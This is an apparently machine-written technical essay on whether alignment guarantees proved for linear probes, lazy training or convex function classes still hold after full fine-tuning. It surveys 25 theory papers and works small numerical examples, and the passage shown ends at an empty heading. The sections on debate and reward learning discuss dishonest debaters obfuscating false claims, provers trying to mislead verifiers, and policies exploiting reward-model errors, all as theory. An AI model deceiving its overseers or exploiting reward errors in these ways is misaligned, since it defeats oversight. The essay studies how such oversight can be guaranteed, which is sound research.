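# Do Alignment Guarantees Proved for Linear Probes Hold After Full Fine-Tuning?

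## Linear probes, full fine-tuning and the assumptions that simplify proofs

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Some researchers prove theorems about this, for example that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels will be more accurate than the weaker model, or that a reward model learned from human comparisons will come close to the preferences behind them. To prove such theorems, they need a learner simple enough to reason about, and they often choose a linear function on top of a neural network whose inner layers stay fixed. Developers who turn a raw language model into a product usually change the inner layers too. Whether a theorem still applies to their model depends on which parts of the simplification its proof relies on.

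### Features, heads and post-training

A neural network passes an input x, such as a passage of text, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, and the vector that reaches the output layer is called the network's features, or its representation of x. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the predictor as f(x) = v·g(x), where g(x) is the feature vector and v, the head, holds one coefficient per feature. A language model has one such v for every word or word fragment it can output. Linear probing trains v on new data and keeps the layers that compute g fixed at their pretrained weights. Full fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights and runs gradient descent on all of them, so g changes along with v.

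Post-training follows pretraining and typically includes supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and the update favours those that receive high scores. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model provides the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the steps: developers fine-tune on demonstrations, fit the reward model to human rankings, then optimize against it, usually with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. That penalty applies to output probabilities, so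 the model's features can still change.

Recipes differ a good deal in how they combine these stages, and the three described here don't much resemble fitting a head to fixed features. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers trained five separate reinforcement-learning experts, merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist models that serve as teachers for a single released model.

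Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, sits between a linear probe and full fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. The rank r is the inner dimension of the product BA. On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. But freezing W₀ does not freeze the features, because the layer's output changes as soon as BA is nonzero, and so does the input to every later layer. The fact that most of the stored weights stay fixed is therefore not enough for a theorem about linear probes to cover LoRA.

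How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects earlier comparisons. In one, covering more than 100 tasks, LoRA averaged 1.96 points lower. Another found that accounting for 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning's weight change takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, however, found equal performance on small and medium instruction-tuning sets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. LoRA fell behind once the dataset outgrew the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines attributes the reinforcement-learning result to how little information the rewards carry relative to that capacity. A run with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each provides perhaps 320,000 bits of reward information, while a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters.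 Low rank limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it moves along them.

### Why a linear head is easy to analyse

Suppose the features are fixed and the loss on each example is a convex function of the prediction, as squared error and logistic loss are. The prediction v·g(x) is linear in v, so the total loss is convex in v. If gradient descent converges, it therefore converges to a minimum of the total loss. Several heads may reach that minimum if some features are redundant, but a small penalty on the size of v selects one of them. A proof can then refer to "the minimiser" without considering how training reached it.

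As v varies, the predictions on the training inputs form a flat subspace. Minimizing squared error picks the point in that subspace nearest to the labels. The leftover error is perpendicular to the subspace, so Pythagoras's theorem relates the distances between the labels, the fitted predictions and the predictions of any other linear predictor.

Error bounds for linear probes are easy to prove. With k linearly independent features, n examples and label noise of variance σ², ordinary least squares has an expected excess squared error of σ²k/n, averaged over the training inputs, provided the true function is linear in the features. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, that error is 1% of the noise variance. The formula also requires that the features were chosen without using these labels. Full fine-tuning uses the labels to change the features, so k no longer measures how much freedom the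 learner had to fit them.

Once g can change during training, the loss is no longer convex in the weights. Kumar and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning a pretrained network and training the same network from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in their initial weights. Analysing the minimisers alone therefore cannot distinguish the two methods. A proof has to analyse the path of training, which has no known closed form even in their two-layer linear model.

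### Three assumptions that often travel together

Papers often describe a result as holding "in the linear setting", which can mean a linear head on frozen features, the lazy regime, or a convex class of functions. The first, used above, is the strictest.

In the lazy regime every weight may move, but the network stays close to its first-order approximation. Let θ stand for all the trainable weights and θ₀ for their values when fine-tuning begins. The linearised model is

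f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and the angle brackets denote an inner product. This model can be as complicated a function of x as the network itself; it is linear only in the change of the weights. The gradient plays the part of a feature vector with one entry per weight, hence the name tangent features. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, bound the approximation error on the training data by a constant times ‖θ − θ₀‖². The constant measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

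This approximation is always good near the start of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, reserve the word "lazy" for the less expected case in which the true and linearised training paths stay close until training stops. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, split the idea into two conditions. Each step must change the output by roughly what the gradient predicts, and the gradient must stay roughly what it was at the start. The first condition holds almost automatically if the steps are small enough, so the assumption depends mainly on the second.

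The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a compact way to track the gradient. It is the inner product

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩,

and it measures how far a small training step on x′ shifts the output at x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In a finite network it varies. Their theorem also starts from random weights, whereas post-training starts from pretrained ones, so a large model is not lazy just because it is large. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bound the gap to the linearised model by adding a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Without some such restraint, fine-tuning may or may not be lazy, and one has to measure it. Nor is laziness obviously desirable: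 Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks became less accurate when forced into it.

A linear probe is a special case of the linearised model. Write the network as f(x; θ) = v·g(x; w), where w stands for the weights below the head. The gradient with respect to v is g(x; w), the feature vector. The gradient with respect to w is a second, usually much longer block. A probe uses the g(x; w₀) block and sets every coefficient in the other block to zero, so any function a probe can represent also lies in the tangent-feature class, which contains many more. The inclusion still holds when the starting output v₀·g(x; w₀) is added, because that output is linear in the features. The kernel splits in the same way, into a term for the last layer and a term for the lower ones. Jacot and colleagues add that, in the wide limit, each hidden unit's activation barely changes but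 the combined change is large enough for the lower layers to learn, so lazy training does not freeze them.

Given the inclusion, one might apply a theorem about fixed linear features to tangent features instead, but the dimension is then much larger. In the 7B model of *K2-Horizon*, the head takes 4,096 features as input, while there are about nine billion tangent features, and a bound like σ²k/n is useless at that size.

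The convex-class assumption applies to the set of functions the learner can choose from, regardless of how weights represent them. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which a set is convex if it contains the weighted average λf + (1 − λ)h for any two of its functions f and h and any λ between 0 and 1. The individual functions need not be convex. Linear heads on shared features qualify because averaging two heads gives another head, and linearised models qualify for the same reason. Ordinary networks of a fixed size generally do not. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit can compute either max(0, x) or max(0, −x), depending on its weights, but it cannot compute their average, |x|/2.

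Yet a function class can be convex without a frozen layer, and the set of all functions is one example. Theorems about convex classes often also assume that training finds the best function in the class, and this needs a separate proof when the features change during training.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows all of this is f(x) = v·b·x, which has one input and two weights. The feature is b·x and the head is v. Suppose training starts at v = b = 1, so the slope is 1, and fitting the data requires a slope of 1.21.

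A probe keeps b at 1 and moves v to 1.21, while fine-tuning moves both. The gradient for v is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to v, so weights that start equal receive equal updates and stay equal. Both finish at 1.1, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. (For small steps, v² − b² stays constant whatever the starting point. Kumar and colleagues rely on the matrix version of this fact, called balancedness.) The linearised model at the same weights has slope 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.20. This is 0.01 too low because it omits the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.1.

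Now suppose a slope of 4 fits the data. Fine-tuning moves both weights to 2, but the linearised model gives a slope of only 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 at those weights, because it leaves out the product of the two weight changes, 1 × 1.

| Target slope | Probe (b stays at 1) | Fine-tuned weights | Linearised slope at those weights | Gap | NTK at x = x′ = 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | v = 1.21 | v = b = 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 2 and 2.42 |
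| 4 | v = 4 | v = b = 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 and 8 |

The kernel here is v² + b². In the mild case it has already grown by 21%, although the linearised model still accounts for about 95% of the change in slope. In the other case the kernel has quadrupled and the linearised model misses a third of the change. Chizat and colleagues give a rule of thumb for squared loss: training should be lazy if the distance to the target times the model's curvature, divided by the squared size of its gradient, is far below 1. Here that quantity is 0.105 for the near target and 1.5 for the far one. The scale of the starting weights matters as much as the distance. Starting from v = b = 10, the same increase of 3 in the slope, from 100 to 103, moves each weight by only about 0.15, and the linearised model's slope is off by about 0.02.

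The example also shows that a class can be convex when the loss is not. The functions v·b·x are all the straight lines through the origin, and an average of two such lines is another, so the class is convex. But the loss is not convex in the weights. For a target slope of 1, the squared error (vb − 1)² is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but it equals 1 at the midpoint (0, 0). The gradient is also zero at that midpoint, so gradient descent started there stays there, although the class contains a perfect answer. Conversely, linear heads that may use only one feature at a time form a non-convex class, because averaging two of them can give a head that uses two features, even though squared error is a convex function of the coefficients.

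The example understates how much the probe and the fine-tuned network can differ, because with a single slope to learn they end up as the same function. When b is a matrix and x is a vector, two models that agree on every training example can disagree elsewhere.

### Five verdicts on a guarantee

A guarantee proved for one of these simplified learners has five possible outcomes when fine-tuning changes the features. It holds unchanged if its proof never used the simplification, or if an equally strong argument can replace the step that did.

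A guarantee holds with an added error term if its conclusion is still true in a looser form. Charikar and colleagues give an example of this when they drop a different assumption, realisability, under which the strong model's class contains the true target. Their inequality still holds, with extra terms for the finite sample and one of order √ε, where ε is the smallest error any member of the class can reach.

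If the added term grows too large, the guarantee is still true but no longer useful. The bound of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linearisation grows with training time, even with their penalty in place, so after a long enough run it is too loose to rule out any gap that would matter.

A guarantee fails if some case meets all its other conditions but contradicts its conclusion. A gap in the proof is not enough, because the conclusion may be true for another reason. Without a new proof or a counterexample, the question remains open, even if the conclusion holds in experiments.

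## How often alignment proofs assume a frozen or linearised model

In a sample of 25 theoretical papers on aligning and overseeing AI models, 13 depend on fixed features, a linearised network or a convex class of functions for their main results. Four model how features change during training. The other eight either allow a general class of functions without modelling how training searches it, or have no model of a learner.

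The sample covers weak-to-strong generalization, reward learning, preference optimization and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. A paper qualified if it appeared between 2021 and 2026, proved at least one theorem about supervising a model with an imperfect signal (weak labels, human comparisons, a limited judge), and described its learner clearly enough to classify. Twenty-one of the 25 papers date from 2024 or later. The sample is hand-picked and more than half of it concerns weak-to-strong generalization, so its percentages are not estimates for alignment theory as a whole. Each paper counts once, under the assumption behind most of its main theorems.

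### Fixed features, lazy training and convex classes

Ten of the papers train only a linear function. Two of these use random features, a two-layer network whose bottom layer is random and never changes: *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026). Three more use linear regression or classification. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) studies least squares in high dimensions. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) mostly uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses classifiers on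 Gaussian inputs.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) covers any student whose predictions are linear in its training labels. That includes a linear head on a frozen representation, kernel ridge regression, and gradient descent on either one if it starts from zero and stops at a preset time. Training such a student on a 50:50 blend of two supervisors' labels gives exactly the average of the two students trained on each supervisor's labels separately. Choosing supervisors then reduces to choosing weights for a fixed set of trained students. Li and Cai point out that nonlinear fine-tuning and retuning the hyperparameters for each blend both break this property.

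The other four papers in this group concern reward learning and preference optimization. They assume that the true reward for a response a to a prompt x is ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, where the feature map φ is known and only the vector θ has to be learned. This model is used in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2023), *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026). *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extends it to the language model itself, whose log-probabilities are then linear in fixed features apart from a normalising term.

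Only one paper relies openly on the lazy regime. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse linear probing and then remark that the analysis "naturally extends" to general fine-tuning, with tangent features replacing the pretrained ones, because fine-tuning stays approximately in the kernel regime. They support this premise by citing earlier work, including the study by Malladi and colleagues, rather than proving it themselves. If a training run leaves the lazy regime, their theorem still covers the probe but not that run. They also acknowledge that, since a lazy model learns few new features, the pretrained ones must already be good enough for the task.

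The two papers on convex classes also come close to assuming a frozen representation. Charikar and colleagues allow any convex class of functions on top of the strong model's representation, and their main example is the last linear layer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification and concede that the strong model's class of functions may not be convex in most practical scenarios.

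In classification, even a linear probe can fail this condition, because the theorem applies to predicted probabilities. For example, suppose one logistic head on a single feature z always outputs 0.5 and another has log-odds of 4z. At z = 0, 1 and 2, the averages of their probabilities are 0.5, 0.741 and 0.750, which correspond to log-odds of 0, 1.05 and 1.10. A logistic head's log-odds lie on a straight line in z, and these do not, so the average of the two heads is not a logistic head. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead train a weighted average of k logistic heads on the strong model's representation, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. In their experiments, k = 100 was enough for the gain to match the theory closely. Averaging makes the set of heads nearly convex, but the representation is still fixed.

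### Four analyses in which features change

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, train only the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network and keep the second fixed, which is the reverse of a random-feature model. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also train the first layer of a two-layer network, but start it from weights that already reflect some pretraining. The student in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns only a single direction w, and its prediction is a fixed nonlinear function of w·x. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, train the first layer of a reward model, freeze it, and then fit the output layer.

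Unlike the linear proofs, these cover non-convex training. But all four use synthetic data, and none covers training two layers at once. Full fine-tuning of a language model changes dozens of layers together, so these theorems don't apply to it either.

### The count

Four papers let the learner choose from a general class of functions, which need not be linear or convex. Two are on weak-to-strong generalization: *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The other two are on preference optimization: *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024).

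The last four papers do not model a learner. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a reward model whose average error is already known. The other three concern games between AI systems: *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), both by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, and *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

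| Assumption about the learner | Weak-to-strong generalization | Reward learning and preference optimization | Scalable oversight | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head or random features | Ildiz and colleagues; Li and Cai; Medvedev and colleagues; Moniri and Hassani; Oliveira and Paquette; Wu and Sahai | Li and colleagues; Nika and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | none | 10 |
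| Lazy regime | Dong and colleagues | none | none | 1 |
| Convex class | Charikar and colleagues; Mulgund and Pabbaraju | none | none | 2 |
| General function class, training process left out | Lang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | none | 4 |
| Feature learning | Awano and Suzuki; Oh and colleagues; Yao and colleagues | Higuchi and colleagues | none | 4 |
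| No learner model | none | Fluri and colleagues | Anil and colleagues; Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023); Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 3 | 25 |

The top three rows hold 13 of the 25 papers, or 13 of the 21 that model a learner. A few placements are debatable. Moniri and Hassani study three mechanisms, two using ridge regression and one that is nonlinear, and counting their paper as feature learning would lower the 13 to 12. Xu and colleagues demonstrate their main sufficient condition only in a ridge regression example, and the policy bounds of Higuchi and colleagues apply after the features are frozen. Moving both of these papers into the top three rows would raise the 13 to 15.

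All four papers that let features change date from 2025 or 2026, but simpler models are still in use. Of the six papers from 2026, three let features change and three train only a linear function.

### How researchers describe their own field

Researchers who work on these theorems describe the field similarly. Awano and Suzuki sort earlier weak-to-strong theory into two groups, abstract frameworks that do not analyse gradient-based training and studies of linear or random-feature models. They count only two earlier papers, one by Oh and colleagues and one by Moniri and Hassani, as first steps towards feature learning. Oh and colleagues made the same distinction in 2025 and noted that even in the random-feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues, "the trainable component is still linear."

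In offline alignment, a model learns from a fixed set of preference data. Higuchi and colleagues write that theory on offline alignment typically assumes the reward is a linear function of fixed, known features. Li and colleagues make the same assumption and call it standard and widely used.

Researchers agree less on how to label individual works than on the overall picture. Yao and colleagues list the work of Wu and Sahai and that of Medvedev and colleagues under feature learning and representation dynamics, while Awano and Suzuki put both among the linear and random-feature models. The labels differ partly because "feature learning" can refer to any theory in which the quality of the features matters, or only to one in which training changes them. The table uses the narrower meaning.

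There are good reasons to start with a simple model. Oliveira and Paquette chose random features because a model's strength is then defined by its width, and because they can write the errors of teacher and student explicitly. They also note that random-feature models show some of the same phenomena as deep networks and are a standard surrogate for them. Awano and Suzuki suggest another reason. Strong models outperformed their weak supervisors even under linear probing in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), which began this line of research. A theory of linear probes therefore explains an observed result. But full fine-tuning did better in the same experiments, and a linear theory does not explain the difference.

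### What general function classes require instead

Theorems about general function classes do not assume frozen features, but they make other assumptions. Lang and colleagues' guarantee covers any classifier that nearly minimises its disagreement with the weak labels. It requires that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the trained classifier usually gives neighbouring inputs the same answer.

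The paper gives a small example of why low training error is not enough. Suppose the weak supervisor labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that counts words can put all its weight on those two words, match every weak label and learn nothing beyond the rule. A linear probe on a good sentence representation does better than the rule, although it is trained on the same labels. The theorem's second condition rules out students that behave erratically on similar inputs, and researchers can test a fully fine-tuned model for it directly. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning will produce a model that satisfies this condition.

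Xu and colleagues assume neither convexity nor realisability, and their inequality holds however the student was trained. It includes an error term, and the student is certain to beat the teacher only if that term is small enough. They prove that the term vanishes for a sufficiently large student in ridge regression, where the features are fixed. The inequality still holds for a fine-tuned network, but the error term has to be estimated to know whether the inequality guarantees an improvement.

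The two papers on preference optimization assume that the set of available policies (language models viewed as rules for choosing responses) contains the best one and that the algorithm finds the exact optimum of its objective within that set. Their bounds shrink roughly as √(log N / n), multiplied by other factors, where N is the number of policies in the set and n is the number of comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter has up to 2^(128 billion) settings, so log N can be as large as 89 billion. Counted this way, the square root stays above 1 until there are about 89 billion comparisons. The theorems would allow the features to change, but they would guarantee nothing useful at any realistic sample size. A finer measure of the set's complexity might give a useful number, but finding one for deep networks is a hard problem.

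### Debate and prover-verifier games

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and drew an analogy to complexity theory. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation and reads a single argument can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose correct answers have short proofs. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains the problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and is believed to be much larger than NP.

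Debate helps because the debaters narrow the argument. A complicated claim might hold only if every objection has a reply that survives every further objection, and so on. The judge could never explore the whole tree of objections and replies. But if each debater always picks the strongest move, the debate follows one path through the tree, and the judge checks only the last step.

The 2018 result assumed the honest debater had unrealistic computing power. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocols, the honest debater succeeds with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially many. Their 2025 protocol addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many parts that its opponent cannot feasibly find the flaw. Under a stability assumption, this protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its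 opponent.

In prover-verifier games, which have a related structure, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to persuade a weaker verifier of an answer, whether or not it is correct. Anil and colleagues asked which rules of play have equilibria where the verifier accepts correct answers and cannot be fooled. They found that the order of play matters and that such equilibria exist when the verifier commits to its strategy first.

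The assumptions of these theorems don't involve features, heads or kernels, so full fine-tuning does not contradict them. A linear-probe theorem assumes limits on what can change during training, and this assumption fails as soon as the lower layers move. A debate theorem instead assumes that training has brought the players to optimal or equilibrium play. A debater with more trainable weights may well come closer to optimal play than one with a frozen representation. But gradient descent can stop short of the best strategy even when the network can represent it, as in the two-weight example started at zero.

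Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) separate these issues in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their argument rests partly on the claims that training has made the system good at the debate game and that good performance in the game implies the system is mostly honest. The complexity theorems support the second claim, but support for the first has to come from training itself, including evidence that the system has explored enough strategies. Anil and colleagues gathered evidence of this kind on small algorithmic tasks by freezing a trained verifier and optimising the prover's messages directly to mislead it. The verifier remained robust, but this is evidence about those networks, and a language model would need its own test.

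### A reward model of known accuracy

Fluri and colleagues study what follows when a reward model has a low average error on some distribution of data and a policy then maximises the learned reward. Their theorems don't depend on how the reward model reached that error, so they apply equally to a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned network.

They prove that if the data distribution covers every possibility, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, which is the true reward lost by following the learned one. But however small the error, regret can still be large for some realistic data distributions. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and one response with a true reward of 0 makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model that scores this response 1 and every other response correctly has an average error of only 0.001. If the best other response has a true reward of 0.99, a policy that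 maximises the learned reward will always choose the worthless response and lose 0.99.

If every response makes up at least 0.1% of the data, the regret is at most 1,000 times the average error, so an error of 0.00001 would limit the regret to 0.01. A language model can produce far more responses than any dataset could cover at that rate, so the error would have to be much smaller to give the same limit. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures still occur when training applies the usual penalty for moving the policy away from a reference model. The obstacle to a useful guarantee here is limited data coverage, which would remain even if the reward model's features stayed fixed.

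## Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs: a case where fine-tuning provably loses the guarantee

A linear probe trained on only some kinds of input can still be right about other kinds if its frozen features are good. Kumar and colleagues proved this for a simple network, and also proved that full fine-tuning of the same network on the same data gets some of the other inputs wrong. Test inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution. For example, photographs are out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on sketches. Reward models routinely have to score out-of-distribution inputs, because developers train them on a sample of prompts and responses and then use them on new ones.

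### The two-layer linear model

The network computes f(x) = v·Bx, where the matrix B turns an input with d entries into k features and v is the head. Kumar and colleagues suggest typical sizes of 10,000 input entries, 100 features and training examples that span 5,000 dimensions. The correct answers come from a network of the same form, y = v\*·B\*x, so the true weights on the input are w\* = B\*ᵀv\*. The loss is squared error.

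In this model, pretrained features are good if the starting matrix B₀ is within a small distance ε of B\*, up to a rotation that the head could undo. The training inputs span a subspace S that misses some directions, but the test inputs cover those too. The head starts at zero or at random values, like a new output layer added for a new task. Training then takes very small gradient steps.

For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to B is 2(v·Bx − y)vxᵀ. Every update to B is a sum of such terms, each ending in xᵀ for some training input x. If u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then xᵀu = 0 and the features Bu never change. The features of the training inputs do change, and Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. Because the same head is applied to both sets of features, its predictions get worse on the unchanged features as it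 adjusts to the changed ones.

A probe avoids this because B stays at B₀. Its loss is convex and has a single minimum if the training inputs use every feature. When the features are perfect, the true head has zero loss, so it is that minimum and gradient descent finds it. The probe then predicts correctly on all inputs, including those in directions absent from the training data. With slightly imperfect features, the probe makes some errors, but under mild conditions the ratio of its out-of-distribution loss to the fine-tuned model's goes to zero as ε goes to zero.

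### An example with two axes

Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the model has a single pretrained feature that matches them exactly. All training inputs lie along the first axis, and the correct answer for x = (1, 0) is 0.6. The head v starts at 0.

The probe has to satisfy 0.6v = 0.6, so it learns v = 1. On the second axis it predicts 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is correct.

Fine-tuning changes v and the first feature weight, b₁, but b₂ stays at 0.8 because no training input has a component along the second axis. As in the earlier two-weight network, small steps conserve a difference of squares, here v² − b₁² = 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. Training ends when v·b₁ = 0.6, so v ≈ 0.668 and b₁ ≈ 0.898. On the second axis the model predicts 0.668 × 0.8 ≈ 0.535, a third below the true value of 0.8. Both models fit the training data perfectly, so they have the same training loss.

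Stopping early would make this worse. The head v rises steadily from 0 to 0.668, so the prediction on the second axis rises from 0 to 0.535 and is closest to the true value, 0.8, at the end of training. It would reach 0.8 only if v were 1. Because the difference is conserved, b₁ would then have to be 1.166, and the model would predict 1.166 on the first axis instead of 0.6.

### The lower bound on the fine-tuned model's error

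The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose the fine-tuned model did have a small error everywhere. Its features outside S are still the pretrained ones, so its head would have to be close to v\*. But small-step training conserves the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ, so the head cannot travel from a distant starting point to v\* unless B changes a good deal as well. A change of that size would spoil the predictions on S, which contradicts the assumption. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds at every moment of training:

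√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the mean squared error on out-of-distribution inputs. Σ is the matrix of average products of pairs of these inputs' entries, and its smallest singular value, σ_min(Σ), measures how much the inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. θ is the largest angle between the pretrained feature directions and the directions missing from the training data. φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²| measures how poorly the starting head v₀ aligns with the true head v\*.

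In the two-axis example, if the test inputs have a mean square of 1 along each axis and are uncorrelated across the two axes, then cos θ = 0.8 and φ, k and ‖w\*‖ are all 1. The bound is 0.8/4 = 0.2, and the actual root-mean-square error is 0.265. The probe's guarantee of zero error with perfect features therefore fails under full fine-tuning, whatever the stopping time.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of features grows, though. With 100 features and everything else unchanged, it falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and a feature error ε of 0.02 then makes the right-hand side zero. The theorem would still hold, but it would no longer rule out a perfect fine-tuned model. It shows that fine-tuning can cause harm, but experiments are needed to measure how much it causes in practice.

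Fine-tuning has an advantage on familiar inputs. If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, usually no head on top of them fits the training data exactly, but fine-tuning can correct the features until a head fits. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, fine-tuning has strictly lower in-distribution error than the probe.

### Image classifiers in 2022

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten distribution shifts in image classification, using ResNet-50 networks for most datasets and a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing in-distribution (85% against 83%) but less accurate out-of-distribution (59% against 66%). The models are old and small by current standards, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

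| Test | Probing | Fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Out-of-distribution, average | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet: trained on sketches, tested on photos, clip art and paintings | 79.7% | 55.5% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1: a new test set collected much like the training data | 82.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% |

Early stopping did little to close the gap. Fine-tuning improved to 61.3% when the researchers chose its stopping point and learning rate using the out-of-distribution test data, which a developer normally couldn't do. Probing reached 67.1% with its setting chosen the same way.

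Fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on the two smallest shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely imitate the original datasets. It was also more accurate when the pretrained features were worse. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs whose test species differ from the training species, probing led by 82% to 78% with a good pretrained network, but fine-tuning led by 71% to 66% with an older checkpoint that was about 10% less accurate on ImageNet.

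The two-axis example shows why poor features hurt a probe: freezing the representation preserves what pretraining got wrong as well as what it got right. Suppose the pretrained features are (0.28, 0.96) and the truth is still (0.6, 0.8). To fit the first axis, the probe sets v ≈ 2.14, which makes it predict 2.06 on the second. Fine-tuning ends near v = 0.75 and predicts 0.72 on the second axis, much closer to the true value of 0.8.

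The measured feature movement only partly supports the theory. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The theory predicts this order, but in the linear model the features of an input perpendicular to the training data do not move, whereas here the features of unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. On a dataset of satellite images, the features of unfamiliar images moved further than those of familiar ones. A deep network shares its lower layers across all images, so training on some images changes the features of others. The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can damage useful features, but weaker evidence that the exact mechanism in the proof causes the damage.

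### Probing first and fine-tuning afterwards

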